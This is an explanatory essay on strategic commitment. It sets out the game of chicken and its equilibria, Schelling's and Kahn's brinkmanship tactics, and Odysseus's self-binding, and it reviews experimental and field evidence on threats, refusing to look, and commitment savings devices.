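# The game of chicken and Odysseus-style self-binding: why strategic precommitment tends toward automation

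## The two problems: chicken and Odysseus at the mast

A commitment, or precommitment, is a step that someone takes now to remove a later option or attach a penalty to it. People usually do better with more options, since they can ignore the ones they do not want. The study of commitment concerns the exceptions, where a person gains by giving up discretion, the power to decide at the time of acting. Two stories are the standard illustrations. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, the one who swerves loses, and a driver who plainly cannot swerve may win. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will soon hear the Sirens and want to steer towards them.

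### The game and its equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that record how good each combination of choices is for each player. In chicken, each of two players wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The drivers, Anna and Ben, each pick "swerve" or "straight" without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Anna's payoff first and Ben's second.

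| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Anna goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver gets 0 for a tie, 1 for a win, −1 for the humiliation of swerving alone, and −10 for a crash. Any other numbers would also give a game of chicken, as long as each driver prefers winning to a tie, a tie to losing, and losing to a crash.

A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If Ben swerves, Anna gets 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so she should go straight. If Ben goes straight, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so she should swerve. Her best response is always the opposite of what Ben does. This depends on the crash being worse than the humiliation. If the payoff from a crash were between −1 and 0, each driver would do best by going straight whatever the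 other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, describes this as "no regrets", meaning that neither player, after seeing what the other did, wishes to have chosen differently. A crash is not an equilibrium, because both drivers wish they had swerved. If both swerve, that is not an equilibrium either, because each could have won by going straight. The only two equilibria are the outcome in which Anna goes straight and Ben swerves and the one in which Ben goes straight and Anna swerves.

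Chicken has a further equilibrium in which both drivers use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Ben goes straight with probability *p*. If Anna swerves, she gets 0 when he swerves and −1 when he goes straight, which averages −*p*. If she goes straight, she gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 11*p*. She has a reason to randomise only if these averages are equal, because otherwise she would take the better option. Setting −*p* equal to 1 − 11*p* gives *p* = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so Anna also goes straight with probability 1/10. Both go straight and crash with probability 1/100, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.1.

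In a hundred such encounters, on average, both drivers swerve in 81, one wins and the other loses in 18, and they crash in one. Over time each driver wins as often as he loses, so the entire expected loss comes from the crash. Both would do better if they agreed to swerve every time. But a driver who trusted the other to keep the agreement would have a reason to break it.

The same calculation works if a crash has a payoff of −*C*, for any *C* greater than 1. Going straight then averages 1 − *p* − *Cp*, swerving still averages −*p*, and the two are equal when *p* = 1/*C*. The probability of a crash is 1/*C*². If *C* is 1,000, each driver goes straight one time in a thousand and they collide one time in a million. Worse crashes are therefore less likely, at least when both drivers randomise exactly as the equilibrium requires.

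Lawrence Freedman, an emeritus professor of war studies, wrote in the New Statesman in 2017 that game theorists predicted that both players would swerve. With the standard payoffs, this is the most common result of the mixed equilibrium, but the players cannot both be certain of it, because a player who is sure the other will swerve should go straight. The game has three equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players reach. Biologists, who know the same structure as the hawk–dove game, often find that ownership determines the outcome, so that the animal holding a territory fights and the intruder retreats. In one species of spider, the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives, and that convention is just as stable. Something other than the payoffs has to determine who gives way, and a driver who can supply it can choose the equilibrium he prefers.

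### Where the game and the steering wheel came from

In the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, Californian teenagers drive stolen cars toward a cliff, and the first to jump out is the chicken. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner for nuclear disarmament, described a different version in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). Two drivers start at opposite ends of a long straight road and drive toward each other, each keeping the wheels on one side of the car on a white line. When one leaves the line, the other shouts "Chicken!" as he passes.

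Russell was writing about John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. In a 1956 interview mentioned in Freedman's New Statesman article, Dulles had said that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was a "necessary art". His critics called this brinkmanship, and Russell compared it to the teenagers' game. Russell thought statesmen might play a few times without misfortune, but sooner or later loss of face would seem worse to them than annihilation, and neither side would turn aside.

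Three years before Russell's cars, the economist Thomas Schelling posed a similar problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road too narrow for both. A driver concedes because he thinks the other will not, and each knows the other is reasoning in the same way, so reasoning about expectations alone can't settle who backs up. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in what he called a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The Los Angeles Times' *Chicken Is a Madman’s Game* (1991), a column on the crisis in the Persian Gulf, argued that the driver who can show he is unable to back up is likelier to get his way, regardless of the amount of dynamite or the size of the trucks. The column dates Schelling's question to about thirty years earlier, which is roughly when Schelling (1960) reprinted the essay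 as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, four years after it first appeared.

The image of the driver who throws away his steering wheel comes from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation who later co-founded the Hudson Institute. The best-known version is in Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), and it illustrates a principle that Schelling had published nine years before. A skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses, and once the car is moving fast pulls off the steering wheel and tosses it out of the window. Kahn had made a similar point without cars in a 1962 passage, which Wohlstetter (2010) reprints in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings. It describes the bargaining advantage of a man who announces that one side must be reasonable and that it will not be him. By 1965 Kahn had named this family of tactics the "rationality of irrationality".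 A reviewer of *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books likened his account of escalation, a "competition in risk-taking", to adolescent chicken.

Brinkmanship has since come to mean, more narrowly, pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, take the idea from Schelling's books of the 1960s. The payoff table leaves out this kind of risk, because in the table a crash happens only if both drivers choose to go straight. In the film, however, one driver goes over the cliff by accident, because his sleeve has caught in the car door and he cannot jump.

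### Odysseus and the Sirens

The other story is some 2,700 years old. In Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the sorceress Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, whom he will meet on the voyage home. They sit in a meadow among heaps of dead men's bones and sing to passing ships, and a man who comes near and listens never returns to his wife and children. Circe tells Odysseus to stop his crew's ears with softened beeswax. If he wants to hear the song himself, he should have the men tie him hand and foot, upright against the mast, and if he begs them to free him, they must tie him with more rope.

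Odysseus explains this to the crew before the ship comes within earshot. The wind drops, and the men start rowing. He plugs their ears with softened wax, and they tie him to the mast and go back to their oars. The Sirens offer him knowledge of what Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and of everything that happens on the earth. He longs to listen, and he signals with his brows for the men to release him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. The men take out the wax and untie him only when the song is out of hearing.

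The rope alone would not be enough to hold Odysseus, because he commands the ship and can cancel his own orders. He therefore tells the crew in advance to tie him tighter if he orders them to release him. The wax in their ears keeps them from being drawn by the song as he will be. He could have plugged his own ears too and sailed past safely, but being tied to the mast lets him hear the song and still get home.

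### Two reasons for binding oneself

Odysseus binds himself because his own wishes will change, whereas the driver in chicken binds himself to change what the other driver expects. The rope doesn't affect what the Sirens sing, and Odysseus's plan would work just as well if they never noticed it. A driver who removes his steering wheel makes his car more dangerous, and he gains only if the other driver sees what he has done in time to swerve. The term self-binding fits Odysseus better, since it means committing oneself against one's own later choices.

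Schelling worked on both problems. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine 2024), a history of his thought, describes how his focus moved from using commitment to control others to using it to control oneself. Until the late 1960s he mostly asked how a negotiator or a government could shift an opponent's expectations by restricting its own choices. From 1976 he sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behaviour, and he turned to people who struggle to govern themselves. At a meeting of economists in December 1977 he gave two papers, one on behaviour that influences others through their expectations and one on willpower and overeating. He had seen the connection by 1958, when he mentioned in his RAND work the smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilds and leaves his cigarettes behind. By then the economist Robert Strotz had already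 written of people who "precommit" their future behaviour, and the philosopher Jon Elster later made Odysseus the emblem of the subject.

Throwing away the steering wheel wins a game of chicken only if it changes what the other driver believes, whereas the rope keeps Odysseus from the helm whatever he believes about it. According to Fontaine, Schelling came to picture the person as two selves in a conflict modelled on the Cold War, and he occasionally described self-control as a special case of controlling others. On that view the two problems may look alike, because the Odysseus who hears the song is an opponent of the Odysseus who planned the voyage. They still differ, because the rope restrains the later Odysseus without having to persuade him of anything.

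In both cases, a later self would abandon the plan. Odysseus at the mast wants to go to the Sirens. A driver who has sworn to go straight whatever happens would swerve if he saw the other car still coming, because he would rather lose 1 than lose 10. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best in advance is no longer the one the planner wants when the time comes. Odysseus's plan changes because his desires do, whereas the driver wants the same things throughout. The driver's threat was worth making because it might have worked, but it is not worth carrying out once it has failed. The other driver can foresee this, so the oath alone has little credibility, which is the degree to which others expect someone to carry out a threat or a promise. Throwing out the steering wheel restores credibility because the driver can no longer choose to swerve.

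### Who or what holds the commitment

Someone who wants to bind himself needs a thing or a person to do the binding. One way is to delegate the decision to an agent, human or machine, with its own instructions or incentives. Schelling describes a house buyer who is an agent for a board of directors. The board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, pressing the agent for a higher price is pointless.

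Another way is an automatic mechanism, meaning a rule, device or program that acts when its condition is met, without a fresh human decision. The term covers legal triggers as well as machines, from the time lock on a safe to the doomsday machine that Kahn imagined in 1960. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he has no reason to go above $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Boing Boing's *Brexit, Chicken and Ulysses Pacts* (2017), a blog post that sets chicken beside Odysseus, gives the example of programmers who release their code under an irrevocable free licence. If investors, bosses or a company that wants to buy them out later press them to close the code,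 they have no power to do so.

Many commitments are conditional on what the other side does or has committed to. Dixit and colleagues define a threat as a "response rule", which, like an automatic mechanism, pairs a condition with an action. Odysseus's crew had such a rule, which was to add rope if he begged. They could have disobeyed, though the wax in their ears and the standing order left them little to decide.

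The argument that commitment tends towards automation starts from that remaining human choice. A commitment has value because the later self cannot undo it, but as long as any person keeps discretion over it, someone may persuade, frighten or bribe that person into abandoning it. Opponents know this, and so do people who distrust their own future wishes, so both will trust a mechanism more than a human promise. Those who gain most from binding themselves will therefore tend to give the decision to a rule, device or program that acts when its condition is met.

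## How removing an option can win a game of chicken

The payoffs in chicken do not determine which driver swerves, but a driver can win by making herself unable to swerve. Suppose Anna pulls off her steering wheel while the cars are still far apart, and Ben sees her throw it out of the window. Her car will now go straight whatever he does. He gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves, and Anna wins.

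### From a simultaneous game to a sequential one

The payoffs are the same as before, but Ben now chooses after Anna and knows what she chose, which turns a simultaneous game into a sequential one. Game theorists solve sequential games by backward induction. They work out what the last player will do in each situation he could face, and then what the earlier player should do given those responses.

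Ben's best response is still the opposite of what Anna does, so he will swerve if she has bound herself to go straight, and he will go straight if she has already swerved. Anna can foresee both responses, so she is choosing between a payoff of 1 for going straight and −1 for swerving. She goes straight and gets 1, and Ben gets −1.

How much Anna gains by removing her steering wheel depends on what would have happened if she had kept the wheel. In the mixed equilibrium, where both drivers randomise, her expected payoff would have been −0.1, so she gains 1.1. She gains 2 if both drivers would have expected Ben to win, and nothing if both would have expected her to win anyway.

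The sequential game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Ben resolves to go straight whatever Anna does, and she believes him and swerves. Neither would regret their choice, because Ben's resolution would never be tested. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out, since Ben would abandon his resolution if he saw a car without a steering wheel coming at him. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it passes this check at every point where someone has to decide. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is the one in which Anna wins.

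### What the commitment needs in order to work

*Strategic moves and commitment*, an online textbook chapter that works through the same example, gives two requirements: the other player must be able to observe the commitment, and the player who makes it must not be able to reverse it. Because of the order of moves, the commitment must also come before the other driver has bound himself and leave him able to yield.

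Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to explain the role of timing. Before an accident, each driver reaches a point after which they can no longer prevent it, and one may reach it before the other. If Anna speeds up until she can't stop, while Ben still can, he has the last clear chance and has to use it. But if Ben is already past the point where he could turn, Anna only makes the crash certain by throwing out her steering wheel.

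Ben also has to notice that Anna's wheel is gone. Suppose he intends to go straight and will swerve only if he sees that she has removed it. If he fails to notice with probability *m*, removing the wheel gives Anna an average payoff of 1 − 11*m*. Keeping it and swerving would give her −1, so removing it is worth trying only if *m* is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Even if Ben is unsure of what he has seen, he does better by swerving when he thinks the chance that Anna will go straight is above 1/10. This threshold comes from the mixed equilibrium, and a worse crash lowers it. If the possible loss is large enough, even a commitment that the other side largely doubts can make it give way. This helps Anna, but Ben could use an equally doubtful commitment against her.

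Making a commitment irreversible is harder than it looks. The house buyer bet that he would not pay more than $16,000, but Schelling points out that the seller can offer the other bettor a modest sum to release him. If the other bettor refuses, the seller can threaten to accept $16,000, which would leave that bettor with nothing. Betting with many people would make this harder, because the seller would have to find and pay all of them.

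A commitment that consists of words is easier to escape, because an opponent can help by offering an interpretation under which a concession doesn't count as one. Once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

The last requirement is that the other side must still be able to yield. A union that binds itself to a wage the firm cannot pay will get a strike or a bankruptcy, however strong its commitment. Likewise, a driver who commits to going straight will crash if the other driver has no room to turn or has thrown out his own steering wheel.

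### Threats, promises and the uses of weakness

Schelling called steps like this strategic moves. Throwing out the wheel is an unconditional commitment, because Anna will go straight whatever Ben does. Threats and promises are conditional commitments, in which a player states in advance how she will respond to the other's choices. She threatens to punish the choice she wants to prevent and promises to reward the choice she wants to encourage.

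In Schelling's sense, a threat is a declaration that the person making it has no incentive to carry out, before the event or after. A shopkeeper who says he will match a rival's price cut may not be making a threat, since he may only be describing what it would be in his interest to do. Someone who makes a threat does have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because if the threat works he will never have to. Successful threats therefore demand less of the person making them than successful promises, which have to be kept.

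*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* gives two simple examples of how commitment can help a player. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 4 units and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. The proposer offers 0 to a responder who will accept anything, but offers 2 if he knows she has bound herself to reject anything less. In the trust game, one player can hand money to another, who then decides how much to send back. A selfish recipient would keep it all, so the first player keeps the money. If the recipient can commit to returning 4, the first player should hand it over, and both end up better off.

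A second mover can use a threat to overcome the disadvantage of moving second. Suppose Anna has to choose first and Ben can watch her. Ordinarily she wins. But if Ben has bound himself beforehand to go straight whatever she does, she faces −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so she swerves and he wins. If he has bound himself to copy her, which combines a threat with a promise, she faces 0 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so she swerves and they tie. The outcome depends on who committed first, and that need not be the driver who acts first.

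Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player binds himself to cooperate, the other still does best by defecting. The tactic works in chicken because a driver's best choice depends on what the other driver does.

Schelling argues that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", contrary to the common idea that power belongs to whoever is stronger, richer or cleverer. If one side cannot yield, any concession has to come from the other. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Union officials sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. An American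 negotiator is harder to move if his position is fixed by a law that Congress will not be back in time to amend. The economist Arthur Smithies used the term "coercive deficiency" for spending an annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistible.

In each of these cases, the weakness takes away the power to concede or to avert a shared loss. Being merely poor or badly informed does not help a negotiator.

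### When leading helps, and when it hurts

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the most general answer to whether committing first helps in games other than chicken. It allows the leader, the player who commits first, to choose a mixed strategy, which means announcing probabilities and then being held to them. The paper shows that leadership is advantageous in that, taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as her payoffs from the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best by following a private recommendation from a common source, much as drivers follow a traffic light.

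This is partly because the leader can always announce the strategy she would have used in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower's strategy in that equilibrium is still a best reply. The phrase "as a set" is needed because a follower who is indifferent between two replies may pick the one that is worse for the leader.

Sometimes the leader can do better still by committing to chance. In the following game, Anna again has the first payoff in each pair.

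| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Anna plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, Anna plays up, because it gives her 1 more than down whatever Ben does. Ben therefore plays left, and she gets 1. If she can visibly commit to down, Ben plays right and she gets 2. If she commits to playing down slightly more than half the time, right is still Ben's better choice, and her average rises to almost 2.5. This works only if Ben can check the odds she is using, since a single observed move would not reveal them. In chicken, Anna gains nothing by randomizing, because committing to go straight for certain already gives her 1, the highest payoff in the table.

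Matching pennies shows how commitment can hurt. Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. When they choose at the same time, each does best by picking at random, and each expects 0. If Anna has to commit visibly to heads, Ben shows tails and she loses 1. Committing to toss the coin would keep her expected result at 0, so the harm comes from having to commit to a definite side. A goalkeeper who dives before the penalty taker has kicked has the same problem. Visible commitment helps a player who wants her opponent to adapt to her choice, but in matching pennies Ben adapts by showing the opposite side, which makes Anna lose.

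### When the other driver may have misread the signal

So far Ben has either seen exactly what Anna did or missed it. He could also always look but sometimes misread what he sees. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that, surprisingly, even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first mover's advantage.

In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) discuss this result using an example of two firms that sell the same good. The leader chooses a moderate or large output, and the follower chooses a moderate or small one.

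| | Follower: moderate | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: moderate | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, both choose moderate outputs and get 6 each. If the leader goes first and the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader chooses a large output and gets 7, while the follower chooses a small one and gets 2. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such a market in 1934.

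If the follower occasionally misreads the leader's output, the Stackelberg outcome is no longer an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomising. Suppose both firms expect the leader to choose a large output. The follower then plans a small one and treats any report of a moderate output as a misreading, because it expects the leader never to choose a moderate output. The leader can therefore choose a moderate output without provoking a reaction, and earn 10 instead of 7. In the only remaining pure-strategy equilibrium, both firms choose moderate outputs, as if the follower saw nothing. The result is the same whether misreadings occur one time in ten or one time in a million.

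That result depends on restricting the players to pure strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With the payoffs above and a misreading rate of 1 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses a large output about 99.5 percent of the time and a moderate one otherwise, which gives the follower a reason to take a report of "moderate" seriously. The follower responds to a report of "large" with a small output, and to a report of "moderate" with a moderate one about three times in four. The leader's average payoff is 6.98, slightly less than the 7 that perfect observation would give.

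In chicken, a commitment can still win when observation is noisy, but it is no longer certain to. "Anna goes straight, and Ben swerves whatever he thinks he sees" is still an equilibrium, but "Anna swerves, and Ben goes straight whatever he thinks he sees" is now an equilibrium again too. In the second, Ben is sure that Anna will swerve, so if he seems to see a car without a steering wheel, he assumes he is mistaken. Anna knows that he will ignore what he sees, so she swerves. With perfect observation, backward induction excluded this outcome because Ben could not dismiss what he saw as an error.

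Ben can rely on that excuse only if he was almost certain beforehand that Anna would swerve, though. Suppose he misreads her car 1 percent of the time. If he thought, before looking, that there was more than about a one in 890 chance that she would go straight, then seeing her go straight raises that probability above 1/10, and he should swerve.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make a similar objection to this whole line of results, including one by Felix Várdy in 2004. Várdy showed that the first mover's advantage also disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium if the follower has to pay to look, however small the price, because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that nobody is that sure of another person's behaviour without seeing it. A leader may be irrational, or have unusual preferences or beliefs. As long as the follower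 has any such doubt and would act on what he learned, looking is worth something to him, so the leader can still gain by committing. Their argument is about plausibility, and they acknowledge that it contains no new theorem on the value of commitment. It is persuasive for two strangers on a road but weaker for opponents with a long history, who may have formed fixed ideas of each other.

### Refusing to look

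A commitment works by being seen, so the other player may be better off if he can't see it. In the example of the two firms, the follower earns 6 when it cannot observe the leader's output and only 2 when it can. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer stress that the follower suffers because the leader knows the follower can observe the output, not because of the information itself. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader chooses a moderate output if it puts the chance that the follower can observe at 2/3 or less, and a large output if it puts the chance at 3/4 or more.

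This explains why Herman Kahn's skilful driver wears dark glasses, which protect him from the other driver's commitments. If Ben visibly cannot see, Anna gains nothing by removing her wheel, because it will not affect what he does. The glasses only return the drivers to the original game with its three equilibria, so they do not by themselves make Ben the winner. But even the mixed equilibrium gives him −0.1, better than the −1 he would get by watching her and giving way.

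Schelling describes several defences of this type. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the victim's family, so a law that confined the family as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make the crime unprofitable, though Schelling concedes the idea is perhaps impractical. Employers can assign watchmen in random pairs, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten. When two people bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed, the one known to be unable to receive mail may have the advantage, because nothing the other side writes can deter him from making his own commitment.

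All these defences have to be in place before the other side commits to its threat. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the sender is already bound to carry out the threat. If Anna throws out her steering wheel before Ben puts on his dark glasses, the glasses only keep him from seeing the warning that would have saved him.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would choose not to see an opponent's move when not seeing it helps them. Their subjects at the University of Copenhagen bargained over 100 points. Player A made a demand, and then player B did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what he had asked for. Otherwise both got nothing. A player B who sees a demand for 99 does best by asking for the remaining 1, so theory predicts that player A will demand nearly everything. If player A knows that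 player B cannot see the demand, an even split becomes the natural outcome, and player B's share rises from about 1 to 50.

In the main version, player B decided whether to see player A's demand, and player A learned of this decision before making the demand. Fewer than 40 percent of the B players refused to look in the first of the 15 rounds, but over 85 percent refused by the end, and the average was 70.7 percent. The average was only 18.2 percent when player A could not observe the refusal, and 11.2 percent when player B decided after player A had already made his demand. The subjects therefore learned to avoid the information mainly when doing so would influence the other player, but they needed practice, and some had still not learned this by the last round.

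### What people do with commitments in the laboratory

Experiments have given little support to the prediction that slight noise destroys the advantage of moving first. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) had people play four versions of a game similar to one of Bagwell's examples, and varied the quality of the signal that told the second mover what the first had done. They found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Second movers may have trusted an imperfect signal because they were never certain what to expect, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer would suppose. The finding is also consistent with players having come close to the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens.

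Another experiment, reported in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender* (Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar, 2010), examined threats in the hawk–dove game, which has the structure of chicken. In May 2009, 144 students at the University of Granada played the game and were paid in euros. Each player got 5 if both yielded and 2 if both fought. If only one yielded, that player got 4 and the other got 8. Player A chose a rule that fixed his response to each of player B's two actions, and player B chose an action.

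The researchers varied what player A could tell player B. In one version, player A couldn't send any message. His best rule is then to fight if player B yields and yield if player B fights, so player B should fight and get the 8. In the commitment version, player A could reveal his actual rule before player B chose. He should then pick the rule "fight whatever player B does" and reveal it, so player B should yield and player A should get the 8. In a third version, player A could send any message, true or not, which in theory should leave him no better off than silence. The students played once and then, to their surprise, ten more times, always with a different partner.

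In the first round, participants did not grasp the bargaining power that the binding message gave them. With experience, they gradually began to use it and to turn the payoffs in their favour. *The bargaining power of commitment* (García, Aguilar and Muñoz Herrera, 2015) is a later, revised account of the experiment. Together with the Copenhagen results, the experiment suggests that most people have to discover by trial the tactic of tying their own hands, even in a game with only a few possible moves. In real conflicts, with higher stakes and fewer rounds to learn from, governments and firms may miss the opportunity or discover it late.

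People seem willing to pay for a commitment once they understand it. *Bidding to Commit* (Barclay, 2017) reports two experiments, one with a hawk–dove game and one with the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In each pair, one player was committed to his first action, while the other could change hers in response. The committed players more often got the outcome they preferred. When participants bid for the two roles, most preferred the committed role, although they bid slightly less than it was worth.

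In the Granada and Copenhagen experiments, the laboratory's software enforced the restriction, so a player who had revealed his rule could not break it, and one who had declined to see a demand could not peek. The results are therefore evidence of what a commitment is worth when a program enforces it, but not of how well people can bind themselves. A version of the Granada experiment in which players could announce one thing and do another gives some indication. Many of those players lied to gain an advantage, and their opponents punished them for it.

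## Binding a later self: rules, automatic saving and monetary policy

Someone who binds a later self has to foresee what that self will want, but has no opponent to impress. Robert Strotz formalized this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which has an epigraph from the *Odyssey*. He concluded that someone who picks the best spending plan today will generally not keep to it later if he is free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected happens.

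### Plans that reverse

People discount the future, meaning that they give a pleasure less weight the further off it is. If someone discounts at a constant rate, the weight he gives 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so he keeps to the plan he made in 1956 for dividing his spending between the two years. Strotz showed that this is true only of a constant rate. With any other pattern, the relative weights shift as the dates come closer, and the person drops his plan even though he has learned nothing new.

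Strotz supposed that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future, which economists now call present bias. The usual model multiplies value by a discount factor, δ, for each period of delay, and by a second factor, β, for everything that isn't immediate. *Commitment*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online notes on behavioural economics, gives an example in which δ is 1 and β is ½, so anything in the future counts for half. Smoking next month would be worth 5 to a smoker at the time, and the better health from not smoking would be worth 8 a month after that.

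| | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | 2.5 | 4 |
| When the time comes | 5 | 4 |
| When the time comes, with a stake of 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

A month ahead, both pleasures are in the future, so each counts for half and the smoker plans to refrain. When the time comes, smoking counts in full and health still counts for half, so he smokes. In the last row, he has agreed that if he smokes, he will later forfeit something worth 5. This lowers the value of smoking by 2.5, so he keeps to his plan.

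Strotz described two strategies for a person who foresees such a reversal. One is precommitment. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan from those the person will actually carry out.

Consistent planning can leave a person worse off. Collins imagines someone with the same β who has time for one film: an acceptable one today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. Today the great film is worth 8 to her, so she would like to wait for it. But she knows that next week she will prefer the good film, then worth 10, to the great one, still worth 8. The good film is worth only 5 to her today, so she settles for the acceptable one. A non-refundable ticket to the great film would have let her wait.

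Strotz saw many everyday examples of precommitment. People joined Christmas clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and he himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people did not do it more. His explanation was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

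### What counts as binding oneself

Jon Elster gave the best-known general account in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding oneself as making one decision now to make another decision more likely later. The first decision has to work by setting up some process in the outside world, so giving the car keys to a friend qualifies but a private resolution does not. Defenders of resolute choice believe that a resolution can be enough.

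For most of history the outside process was another person. Seneca mentioned drinkers who told their servants to take them away from the party. Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses because they instruct their judges to ignore even the king's own commands if they are against the law. But a servant or judge may still give in if the master or king is angry enough.

Some websites now help people bind themselves. On stickK, a user names a goal and a sum of money, and the site charges the user's credit card if it receives a report of failure or no report. Collins used it for deadlines during his doctorate, typically staking about $500 that would go to the National Rifle Association if he missed one, and he missed only one. The charge is automatic, but it still depends on a person to report the result truthfully. Users who report on themselves can lie, though they can appoint a referee instead.

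A stake also has to be large enough, which in the smoking example means above 2. With a stake of 1, smoking is still worth 4.5 when the time comes, against 4 for refraining, so the smoker smokes and loses the stake, which leaves him worse off than if he had made no commitment. A person who underestimates his bias can easily make this mistake. If he believes his β is 0.6, he expects refraining to be worth 4.8 at the time and smoking 4.4, so a stake of 1 looks sufficient.

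### Evidence from savers and gym members

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a commitment account in a randomised trial with a bank in the Philippines. The account locked a customer's deposits until a date or total the customer had chosen. The researchers offered it to 710 existing or former clients, and 202 (28.4 percent) opened one. After twelve months, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients assigned to the offer than in the control group. That comparison includes the clients who turned the account down, so the difference isn't simply due to keener savers choosing the account.

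Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save More Tomorrow*, tried a gentler method on American employees, who agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension plan. Their contributions then rose automatically unless they opted out. In the first company to use the scheme, 78 percent of those offered it joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. The company did not assign workers to the scheme at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Philippine trial.

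Later work found much smaller effects over the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American pension plans and looked beyond the first few years. Many employees opt out of the automatic increases, and many leave their jobs and withdraw a large part of the money. After accounting for this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income and automatic increases raised it by another 0.3 percent.

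The Philippine bank kept the money in the account until the agreed date, whereas employees in the American plans could stop their contributions whenever they liked and relied on their own inertia to keep saving. An automatic mechanism that its user can switch off without penalty is convenient, but it is hardly a commitment.

With harder commitments, the problem is that people choose them badly. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered low-income clients in the Philippines an account with regular instalments and let them choose the penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty. Like the smoker with the stake of 1, many clients seem to have known they had a self-control problem but picked a penalty too small to overcome it.

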